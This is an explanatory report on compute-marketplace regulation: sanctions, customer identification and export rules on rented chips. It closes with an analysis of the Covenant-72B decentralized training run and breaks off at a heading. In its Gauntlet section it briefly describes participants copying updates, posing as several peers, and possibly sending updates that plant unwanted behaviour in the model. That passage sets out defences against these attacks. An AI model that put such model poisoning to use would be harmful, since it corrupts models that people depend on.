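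Identity checks let an operator accept that work, but they create records that thieves would want. The privacy notice attached to the Dispersed renter terms covers passport numbers and bank details. The checks also burden every honest renter, and they help only if someone notices a harmful job and connects it to an account. On Dispersed, the host may not read the job, so the first person to notice could easily be a victim.

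Limiting the kinds of jobs accepted is least useful when harmful and harmless work use the same program. If Salad had accepted only Stable Diffusion jobs, it would have excluded password guessing and spam but still let through every image in the 2024 reports. Salad's opt-out let a host avoid taking part, but the company could still send the job to someone else's machine.

An operator could combine the two methods by accepting scene files from anyone and requiring identity documents only from renters who want to run their own containers. This would spare most artists an identity check and focus the checks on customers who can do more damage. Render already has the two services it would need, but its Foundation would have to make document checks routine on Dispersed, where they are currently optional.

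## How sanctions, customer-identification and export rules apply to marketplaces

Operators voluntarily adopted most of the identity checks described so far. As of December 2026, no US law appears to require a GPU marketplace to confirm every renter's name. Sanctions law still forbids American companies from serving certain people and places, even if they don't know who their customers are. The Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for cloud companies in January 2024 but seems never to have finalized it. A newer export rule, in force since November 19, 2026, pushes some large data centers outside the United States to find out who uses their chips.

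### What US sanctions forbid

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most US sanctions. It publishes a list of people, companies and organizations that US persons may not deal with. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under US law, and anyone physically in the country. The ban also covers any unlisted company if people on the list together own at least half of it. Separate embargoes cover nearly all business with Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the Russian-occupied Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine.

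Most of these sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Under this law, OFAC can fine a company even if it neither knew nor had reason to know that sanctions barred it from serving the customer. The maximum civil penalty per violation in 2025 was the larger of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction. A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted willfully. When OFAC sets a civil penalty, it considers what the company knew and how seriously it tried to comply, so careful checks can reduce the fine for a violation.

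If an American operator discovers that a renter with $500 of unused credit is on OFAC's list, it has to stop the job, freeze ("block") the credit instead of refunding it, and report this to OFAC within ten business days. If the renter is an ordinary person in Iran who isn't on the list, the operator normally has to refuse the rental but may have nothing to freeze. OFAC permits some internet services for people in Iran, including certain cloud services that support personal communication, but a GPU rented to train a model wouldn't obviously qualify.

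A marketplace operator violates sanctions if it pays a listed host, just as it does if it rents to a listed customer. Operators therefore have a legal reason to identify hosts, in addition to the commercial reasons that io.net and Vast.ai have.

### Why a declaration is weaker than screening

Many platforms handle sanctions through a clause in their terms. One is RunPod, a GPU cloud company that has also rented out independent hosts' machines. *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, reproduces RunPod's clause as it stood on July 9, 2026. Users declare that they are not on a US sanctions or export-control list, and that nobody on such a list owns them, controls them or acts through them. They also declare that they are not in an embargoed place or part of the Venezuelan government. RunPod can suspend or close an account if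 the declaration is false.

The clause still names Syria among the embargoed countries, although the United States ended its main sanctions program against Syria on June 30, 2025, while keeping some export restrictions. Akash's Homenode terms also list Syria as embargoed. An operator may prefer to be stricter than the law, but someone has to maintain a country list written into a contract.

A declaration puts honest customers on notice and gives the operator a contractual reason to remove dishonest ones. But it doesn't detect a barred customer who lies, and the operator can still be liable because liability doesn't depend on intent. Screening checks the customer's answer against other evidence, such as a login address, a payment record or an identity document. RunPod may well screen its users too, since the clause doesn't rule that out.

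In December 2020, BitGo, a company that provides cryptocurrency wallets, paid $98,830 to settle with OFAC over 183 apparent sanctions violations. The transactions totaled about $9,000 and involved users who seemed to be in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. Until April 2018, customers could open an account with a name and an email address. BitGo then began asking new customers for their country but generally didn't verify their answers. Throughout this time, it recorded customers' IP addresses at login for security purposes but didn't use them to check for sanctions.

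A marketplace that keeps login histories, as Vast.ai does, is in much the same position as BitGo was. OFAC may ask why the marketplace collected evidence of a customer's location and never looked at it.

BitPay's settlement is more directly relevant, because BitPay handles cryptocurrency payments for Vast.ai. The company agreed in February 2021 to pay $507,375 over 2,102 apparent violations. It had screened the merchants who were its direct customers but not the people who bought from them, even though it often had those buyers' IP addresses. By analogy, a marketplace that screened its hosts but not its renters would be checking only one side of each sale.

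OFAC's October 2021 guidance for the cryptocurrency industry recommends checking customers' locations and screening customers against sanctions lists at signup and again as the lists change. It leaves companies to match their checks to their risks. That flexibility is sensible for a business whose customers spend $5, but an operator can't be sure that a particular set of checks is enough.

### How wallet screening works

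OFAC has included cryptocurrency addresses in some entries on its list since 2018. The simplest form of wallet screening checks whether the paying address exactly matches one of those addresses. This is quick and almost free, but OFAC warns that it is unlikely to have listed every address a person uses.

Companies that sell screening software try to work out which addresses a sanctioned person controls beyond those on the sanctions list. On Bitcoin, for example, several addresses that jointly fund one payment usually belong to one owner, because making the payment requires the keys to all of them. The software also follows money from wallet to wallet and recognizes addresses that belong to exchanges and other known businesses. It then reports whether a wallet is on the sanctions list, whether it probably belongs to a sanctioned person, and how much of its money came from suspicious sources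 and through how many transfers.

Someone still has to decide what to do with a partial match. After the Treasury sanctioned the mixing program Tornado Cash in August 2022, an unknown person used it to send small, unsolicited amounts of cryptocurrency to celebrities' public wallets. A rule that rejected any wallet linked to Tornado Cash would have rejected these wallets too. OFAC said it wouldn't prioritize enforcement against recipients of such payments.

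Wallet screening is good at detecting money with a bad history, but it can't show that a customer is acceptable. A wallet with little history gives the software little to analyze, and even a long, clean record doesn't show whether the owner lives in a sanctioned country. Operators have to combine screening with login locations and, for better evidence, the customer's name.

A marketplace that leaves cryptocurrency payments to another company depends on that company to screen wallets against sanctions lists. On Akash, the renter's wallet address is public, so a host could screen it before bidding. Few owners of small machines are likely to buy screening software, though they can check OFAC's own list for free.

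### Tornado Cash and software that nobody controls

Sanctions law assumes that somebody can be told to stop. Tornado Cash tested what happens when the thing that people use is a program.

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on the public blockchain Ethereum. Users paid a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdrew the same amount to another wallet. A cryptographic proof showed that they had made a deposit without revealing which one. Many users wanted ordinary financial privacy. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the North Korean hackers known as the Lazarus Group. On August 8, 2022, the Treasury put Tornado Cash on the sanctions list, along with the addresses of its smart contracts.

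Six users sued, and on November 26, 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that OFAC had exceeded its authority. The law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges reasoned that an owner of property can keep others away from it, and that nobody could do this with the smart contracts at issue because the developers had permanently given up the power to change or remove them in 2020. The court also rejected the Treasury's alternative arguments, finding that these programs weren't contracts in the legal sense, because there was no second party to agree with, and weren't a service, because no person was performing any work.

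The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. The Fifth Circuit's ruling still binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, although courts elsewhere may find it persuasive.

If a compute marketplace matched renters with hosts through a program that nobody could alter, OFAC would have trouble treating the program itself as blocked property, at least in the Fifth Circuit. The court ruled on unchangeable contracts and left the Treasury's power over changeable ones largely intact. Akash's software is changeable because its token holders can vote to replace it. A marketplace on Solana would also be changeable if somebody held a key to change its program.

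A more basic difference is that Tornado Cash's contracts could complete a withdrawal by themselves, while a GPU rental needs someone who owns the machine, pays for the electricity and collects the rent. An American host who leases a machine to a listed person, knowingly or not, is providing that person with a service, even if the auction was automatic. OFAC can also reach the person or company that operates a website leading to the auction. Even if the program itself couldn't be put on the sanctions list, the ruling wouldn't excuse the host or the website operator.

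In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer who co-founded Tornado Cash, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on a charge of conspiring to violate sanctions. His case depended on what he did for the program's users, including running a website for it, and the appeals court's ruling on whether the contracts were property didn't settle that question. The legal position of validators who process a sanctioned wallet's transactions is less certain than the host's, because validators don't choose the customer and may never learn what the lease was for.

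### The identification rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

Sanctions prohibit US companies from serving certain customers, but a company that doesn't identify its customers can still comply if none of them happens to be sanctioned. On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the industry's term for renting out basic computing resources. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, in addition to obeying the existing sanctions and export rules.

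The proposed infrastructure-as-a-service rule drew its authority mainly from two presidential orders, according to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024). Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, concerned foreign hackers who use American servers. President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 added reporting on large AI training runs. Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program, which National Law Review compares to the procedures that banks follow. Providers would have collected a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the IP addresses used to log in. A wallet address would have counted as payment information, but the provider would still have needed the customer's name.

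The duty to verify covered only foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone for some information. An American who had previously needed only an email address to rent a GPU would presumably have had to give some evidence of being American.

The definition of the service was broad. It covered processing, storage or networking on which the customer can run "software that is not predefined", and it included free trials. Applied to the marketplaces, this would have drawn lines in some unexpected places:

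- Vast.ai would almost certainly have been a provider, since it is an American company whose renters run their own containers. Its lack of machines of its own wouldn't obviously have mattered, because the definition turned on who offers the service.
- Overclock Labs would probably have been a provider for customers of the Akash Console, including those on the $1 trial.
- A renter who used a private wallet on Akash might have had no provider except the host. An American with one gaming PC could then have owed the same paperwork as a cloud company.
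- Render's original service would probably have escaped, because customers submit scenes to a predefined program. Dispersed accepts customers' own software, but a Cayman Islands foundation offers it, so the answer could have depended on the role of OTOY, its American partner.

Resellers were important because a cloud company may know its direct customers but not the people they resell to. Under the proposal, an American provider would have had to make sure that its foreign resellers identified their own customers, and stop supplying any reseller that didn't. A foreign host who rented servers from an American cloud and listed them on a marketplace could have been such a reseller, but a host who owned the machines would not have been.

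Private contracts already pass some duties down this chain. SF Compute's *Acceptable Use Policy*, undated and from a marketplace for GPU clusters, gives renters the terms of an underlying supplier, apparently the cloud company DigitalOcean. It forbids any activity "intended to withhold or cloak identity or contact information". The supplier may investigate violations but is not obliged to, whereas the 2024 proposal would have made this sort of investigation mandatory.

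Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* notes that the proposal would also have let Commerce block certain customers from using cloud services, or set conditions on their use, if the department believed they might use the services for malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with capabilities useful for such activity.

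When it announced the proposal, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued that foreign attackers were using American cloud infrastructure against the United States, and that other industries already follow similar KYC rules. The argument is strongest for investigations, because the victim and the police may be unable to identify an attacker who rented a server using a false name and a disposable mailbox.

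Cloud companies objected to how much they would have to find out about their customers. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition, a trade group for hosting and network companies, asked Commerce to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. It also asked for clearer guidance on an exemption for companies with a program to deter abuse. Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024) reports that BSA, another trade group, asked for changes to the requirements on foreign customers' information.

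The certification request has some merit, because providers usually can't read customers' code and would have to guess what a model can do. But a certification about a model, like a declaration about sanctions, relies on the customer's honesty, and the customers Commerce most wanted to hear about would be the least likely to certify honestly.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports. Order 13984 remained in force, so Commerce kept its original basis for requiring identification. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an archived copy of the text from March 2025, still listed the rule as proposed, not final. No final version appears to have been issued by December 2026, and the proposal isn't binding without one.

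Order 14110 instructed Commerce to write KYC rules for cloud computing, but providers never had to follow them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) therefore overstates the order's effect by treating it as a working precedent. The paper argues more convincingly that such a rule has limits, because a customer turned away by one provider can go to others.

### Export law reaches rented chips

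For years, US export law did not restrict cloud computing. The law governs goods, software and technology that leave the country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces it, concluded in 2009 that selling computing power exports none of these. BIS confirmed that position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore apparently rent one in Malaysia.

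BIS began to narrow this gap with announcements that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* dates to May 13, 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told chip suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a data center trained AI models for companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, because of concern that the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that did such training could end up on the Entity List, which restricts access to American goods. The guidance concerned existing law and didn't ban all such rentals, but a red flag obliges a company to ask further questions before going ahead.

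A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of January 15, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) made know-your-customer (KYC) checks a condition for certain licensed chip exports to China. The company that receives the chips must use "rigorous" checks to prevent unauthorized remote access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further in November. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is already in effect, but the agency is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data center gives, or will give, a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, Russia or Iran.

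BIS measures the amount in "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The limit is 12,000,000 for all the access a data center provides to the covered companies, which is equivalent to 758 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of the newer B200 chips would be enough to reach it. Export controls have also covered the RTX 4090 gaming card since 2023, but by the same formula it would take more than 2,200 of those cards to reach the limit.

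Nearly every marketplace host is far below this level when counted alone, but it is unclear whether BIS would count hosts together. The rule combines "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked, including through digital links, to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A marketplace that only lists separate machines doesn't seem to fit that description, but one that spreads a customer's job over many hosts comes closer. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on how sites are added together.

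Unlike the sanctions rules, this rule depends on knowledge, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. A chip supplier must also obtain information about the data center's own customer checks, including whether anyone in the covered countries owns or controls the data center's customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that access through an intermediary counts.

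This could affect marketplaces through their larger hosts. A data center in Singapore that lists a thousand GPUs on a site with anonymous renters may be unable to tell its supplier who uses them, and the supplier may then refuse to sell it more. According to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, which cites a CNBC report of November 17, 2026, Nvidia indicated it wouldn't sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

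Supplying advanced chips to hosts in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now generally requires a license, no matter who rents the chips. Hosts with an American parent company are exempt if their supplier reports the sales each month.

A foreign data center needs a license if it starts serving covered companies above the limit, even if it lawfully bought its chips for another purpose. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. The rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States because they haven't been exported, so a Chinese company that isn't under sanctions can apparently still rent a large cluster in Texas.

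### The dispute over BIS's authority

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security defends the November rule by arguing that companies shouldn't be able to use remote access to get around restrictions on shipping the same chips. Circumstantial evidence supports its concern. National Law Review notes that several Southeast Asian countries rose quickly among the top importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, and that local data centers sold computing power to Chinese customers.

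Lawyers for the industry question whether BIS could do this without new legislation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had itself supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently assuming it needed one. The firm also considers the limit low, because the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed more than twice as much computing power without a license.

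BIS also claims that part of the ban dates from 2023. It now reads a rule from that year as having required a license when a company from one of these countries uses more than half of a foreign data center's computing power, and it asks companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". A data center operator who relied on BIS's published view that cloud services weren't exports has an understandable grievance, although that view didn't cover every arrangement in which someone bought chips specifically for a Chinese customer.

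The bill that BIS supported, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, would add "remote access" to the activities that export law can control. It would define remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, where the Commerce Department finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This definition isn't limited to foreign data centers, so Commerce could also write rules for chips in the United States. The bill itself contains no KYC procedure or size limit.

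The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The firm warns that the bill could disrupt compliance work at cloud companies, which for nearly twenty years have assumed that they export nothing. The Senate had not passed the bill by November 17, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The November rule would then have to rely on the older statute for its legal authority.

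### One rental, three countries' worth of questions

Suppose a company in California runs a marketplace website, and a German firm lists a server with eight H100s on the site. A renter signs up with an email address, pays from a cryptocurrency wallet through an American payment company, and starts a job without any of the three companies knowing the renter's name or nationality.

| Party | Sanctions | Customer identification | Export rules |
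|---|---|---|---|
| California website | Must not serve or pay barred people, even by mistake | No general federal duty to verify the renter, because the 2024 proposal isn't in force | Owns no chips, but must not knowingly support weapons or military-intelligence uses |
| German host | Must obey EU sanctions, and must not cause the website to break US ones | No general duty toward the renter | Needs a license if it serves covered companies above the limit |
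| American payment company | Same duty as the website | May have its own duties under money-laundering law | None specific to the chips |
| Chip supplier | Must not sell to barred buyers | Must ask how a foreign data center checks its customers | Needs a license if it knows of a restricted use above the limit |

If the renter's wallet is on OFAC's list, the website has broken US sanctions law by providing the service, even if only the payment company saw the address. The website can cite the payment company's screening when it asks for leniency, but its case will be weaker if its own records show that the renter logged in from Iran.

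EU law is more lenient toward the German host, because people generally aren't liable if they didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking EU sanctions. Since October 2025, those sanctions have also banned suppliers from providing high-performance computing to the Russian government and to organizations established in Russia, so the host has reason to care where its renters are. But the host normally can't see their accounts, and the website may not share them. The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require the website to identify renters, though it may require the website to identify the host if the website sells to European consumers and isn't a small company.

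If the renter is an ordinary Chinese company that appears on no list, US sanctions don't forbid the rental. The host doesn't need an export license either, because eight H100s have a combined TPP of 126,656, about 1 percent of the November limit. If the host grew to 100 such servers and rented them all to Chinese companies, the total would be 12,665,600 and it would need a license. The German host would then have a duty that depends on who owns its renters, while the California website would hold any account records. Neither could answer BIS's question about ownership from an email address and a wallet.

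The renter could also lease the server on Akash with a private wallet, without going through a website. The German host would still have to comply with EU and export law, but the American company that might have screened the payment would no longer be involved. The host could look up the wallet on the public blockchain before bidding, but even if it found nothing suspicious, it would not know whether its customer was a student in Munich or a company in Shenzhen.

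## Covenant-72B, a language model trained by unvetted participants

A server with eight GPUs, like the one the German host listed, is far too small to train a large language model in a reasonable time. But in decentralized training, twenty such servers can work on one model together over the ordinary internet, even if different people own them. In March 2026, the company Covenant AI published the results of a large decentralized training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join.

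*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72.7 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which here means words or parts of words, not units of cryptocurrency. Organizers of comparable earlier runs had mostly kept lists of approved participants. Covenant AI instead used software to measure how useful each contribution was, which did not require contributors' names.

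### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. The model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the software calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. The software then calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly. To share this work, developers usually give each group of GPUs a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups average their gradients before updating the weights, because otherwise their copies would end up with different weights.

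The gradient has one number per weight. At two bytes each, 72.7 billion numbers take up about 145 GB, and downloading them over a connection of 500 megabits per second (Mb/s) takes about 39 minutes. A peer (one participant) in the Covenant-72B run needed about 40 seconds to calculate a step, so it would have spent nearly all its time waiting. Data centers avoid this problem by connecting machines with links that are hundreds of times faster.

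In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", in which each participant takes many training steps alone before sharing the overall change in its weights. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes a test across continents, with four workers training independently for about 67.5 minutes between exchanges. The participants' copies of the model drift apart in that time, which can make the final model worse. Each exchange also includes a number for every weight, so the messages remain large.

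### How SparseLoCo shrinks an update

Covenant AI used SparseLoCo, a newer method that keeps DiLoCo's long gaps between exchanges of updates and also sends only a small part of each update. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Two of the paper's four authors, Sarfi and Lidin, work at Covenant AI.

Every peer starts a round with the same weights, θ. It takes 30 steps on text assigned to it, using a standard training algorithm called AdamW, and ends with its own weights, θᵣ. The difference is the pseudo-gradient:

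Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

If a weight falls from 0.50 to 0.47, for example, its pseudo-gradient is 0.03. The peer adds this to eᵣ, a store of changes that it held back in earlier rounds, and compresses the sum:

sᵣ = Q(Top64(0.95 × eᵣ + Δᵣ))

Top64 divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 values in each block that are furthest from zero, about 1.6 percent of them. Q rounds these to one of four levels, so each value fits in two bits. The peer sends the result, sᵣ, and stores whatever it left out:

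new eᵣ = 0.95 × eᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

This last step is called error feedback. Without it, a weight that changed by a small but steady amount might never make the top 64. If the weight changes by 0.010 every round, the stored total grows from 0.010 to 0.0195 and then to about 0.0285, until it is large enough to send. Some information is still lost, because the factor of 0.95 shrinks old leftovers by 5 percent a round, although Lidin and colleagues describe error feedback as preventing any loss.

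Each peer then downloads the updates selected for that round, averages them and applies the average:

new θ = θ − α × average of the selected sᵣ

All peers make the same change to the same starting weights, so their copies match again. The organizers set α to 1 for most of the run and lowered it to 0.65 when progress slowed near the end.

The size of an update follows from these settings. Each value needs two bits for its level and 12 bits for its position among the 4,096 in its block:

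72.7 billion ÷ 64 × 14 bits ≈ 15.9 billion bits ≈ 2 GB

Lidin and colleagues report that the updates were more than 146 times smaller than uncompressed ones. This figure is correct if the uncompressed numbers have 32 bits. Compared with the 16-bit numbers common in training, the updates are about 73 times smaller. Exchanging updates once every 30 steps reduces the traffic by a further factor of 30.

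Sarfi and colleagues tested how much this compression reduces quality in much smaller models. With 512 million parameters, eight workers and an exchange every 15 steps, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69, DiLoCo 2.76 and SparseLoCo 2.70 (lower is better). SparseLoCo's updates were 17 MB each and DiLoCo's 512 MB. When they limited connections to about 300 Mb/s, a speed they consider common for machines rented on Vast.ai, SparseLoCo reached DiLoCo's final loss about two hours before DiLoCo did.

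The results were worse with more workers and longer gaps between exchanges. When 16 workers sent about 1.6 percent of their values, as in Covenant-72B, the loss was 2.76 with an exchange every 15 steps and 2.92 with one every 50. Covenant-72B used a gap of 30 steps, but it is 140 times larger than the model in these tests and may respond differently. Nobody trained a second 72-billion-parameter model on the same text in a data center for comparison, which Sarfi and colleagues attribute to the cost.

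### How Gauntlet scores a stranger

Peers joined through Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards AI work with a cryptocurrency called TAO. Bittensor is divided into subnets, each with its own task and rules. Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3, and Targon, the platform that rents out anonymous hosts' machines, has another. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) quotes the promise in the network's white paper that the people who do this work "can exist globally and anonymously."

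A program called Gauntlet decided whose updates to use. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced it with a run that trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters, which people could join without approval or identification. A validator, a participant who puts cryptocurrency at stake and judges the others' work, tries out a peer's update on a random sample of text, D:

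score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − b × sᵣ, D)

L is the loss, and b is a small number that limits how far the validator moves the weights in the test. If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.497 after it, the peer scores 0.003. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

A single score is unreliable because results vary greatly from round to round. The validator also can't test every peer each round, and in the 2025 run it compared only five at a time. Gauntlet therefore feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which estimates each peer's quality from many partial comparisons.

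Peers can read one another's updates, so a lazy peer could submit a copy of another's. One person could also register several times and submit the same update under each registration, much as cheats on io.net listed GPUs that didn't exist. To detect both, Gauntlet assigns each peer particular text to train on. An honest peer's update should reduce the loss on that text more than on randomly chosen text, while a copied update should not.

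The 2025 version also discouraged one person from posing as several weak peers. It set rewards by subtracting the lowest score from each peer's score and squaring the result. A peer that scored 2 after the subtraction got four shares, while two peers that scored 1 got one share each. Someone with ten GPUs would usually earn more by combining them than by registering ten times. This incentive works without identifying who owns the GPUs.

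Simpler checks catch updates that arrive late, have the wrong format or come from a peer working on an outdated copy of the model. In the 72-billion-parameter run, Gauntlet also scaled updates relative to the median size, so a peer couldn't dominate the average by sending enormous numbers.

In their 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a peer could do harm before its rating fell, or misbehave in a way the scores don't detect. The loss on ordinary web text is a narrow test, since an update could improve it and still teach the model something the organizers didn't want. Checking passports wouldn't reveal such an update either, but it would identify someone to hold responsible if the problem were discovered later.

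### The size of the run

An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round of the Covenant-72B run, and Gauntlet used updates from an average of 16.9 peers and never more than 20. The organizers kept more peers active than they needed so that they could quickly replace any that dropped out. They expected each peer to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, so a round with 20 peers would have involved at least 160 GPUs.

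At least 70 different peer IDs contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an ID can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several IDs, so fewer than 70 people or companies may have taken part. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his newsletter (*ImportAI 449*) that about 20 distinct peers carried out the run, a number that fits a single round better than the whole run.

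Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For a model of this type, a good estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token when it makes a prediction, and working out the gradient takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six in total. For Covenant-72B:

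6 × 72.7 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Each round had 20 minutes of calculation and, according to Lidin and colleagues, an average of 70 seconds for everything else. There were about 6,190 rounds, which would take 91 days if none ran late.

Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of 94.5 percent, meaning that peers spent 20 minutes out of every 21 minutes and 10 seconds calculating. This doesn't measure how close the GPUs came to their top speed. In each round, a peer processed 30 batches of 192 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 11.8 million tokens. Over 20 minutes on eight GPUs, that is about 5.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each GPU, roughly a quarter of a B200's peak for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a single eight-GPU server would have needed about three and a half years to do all the training.

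### The 70-second exchange

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give. They assume that no node downloaded at more than 500 Mb/s or uploaded at more than 110 Mb/s. At 110 Mb/s, just uploading a 2 GB update takes more than two minutes. The table compares three assumptions for a round with 20 updates.

| Assumption | Uploading one update | Downloading 20 updates |
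|---|---|---|
| One connection per peer, 14 bits per value | 2.4 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| One connection, with positions stored as compactly as theory allows | 1.6 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
| Eight connections per peer, one for each GPU | 18 seconds | 80 seconds |

Better compression isn't enough to explain the difference. A separate connection for each GPU would nearly explain it, especially in an average round with about 17 updates. But Lidin and colleagues don't mention such connections, and elsewhere they describe 112 GPUs as 14 nodes, which suggests that they use "node" to mean a machine with eight GPUs.

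The July 2026 revision of Sarfi and colleagues' paper presents the 70 seconds as the average from test measurements for a 70-billion-parameter model with 20 peers, and applies the speed limits to a "test node", so the figure may come from a separate test rather than the live run. An earlier measurement has a similar problem. Sarfi and colleagues report a 12-second exchange for an 8-billion-parameter model with 15 peers, although downloading the updates over one 500 Mb/s connection would take over 50 seconds with the same compression.

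If peers had one connection each at these speeds, uploading and downloading would take about 13 minutes a round, and utilization would fall to about 61 percent. The run would still have been possible, but slower. Covenant AI has published the finished model, so the training clearly worked, but its reported efficiency remains unproven at speeds available to many homes. Owners of B200 servers probably keep them in data centers with much faster connections.

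### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in data centers. Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B on 2 trillion tokens, and the open-source project LLM360 trained K2 on 1.4 trillion. The scores are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly without being shown worked examples.

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
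| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 |
| OpenBookQA (applying simple science facts) | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 |

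These results are respectable, given that Covenant-72B took a little over half as much training compute as LLaMA-2-70B, which used roughly 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the same formula. But Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023 and K2 followed in 2024, and by March 2026 the best models were far ahead of both. Matching these older models shows that the method works, but it doesn't put Covenant-72B near the frontier.

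The lead on MMLU also depends on the last 1.3 percent of the training text. The peers used general web pages for most of the run, then finished with about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics. The MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1 during this last stage. Before it, Covenant-72B was behind both older models. Developers commonly finish training this way, but it means the scores reflect the choice of text as well as the training method. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled.

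Covenant AI then trained a chat version on another 14.8 billion tokens, without using the open network. It followed instructions better than the older chat models, scoring 64.7 on the IFEval test, compared with 45.5 for K2's chat version and 40.7 for LLaMA-2's. It came last of the three on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, scoring 55.0 to K2's 69.8.

### Who could have stopped the run

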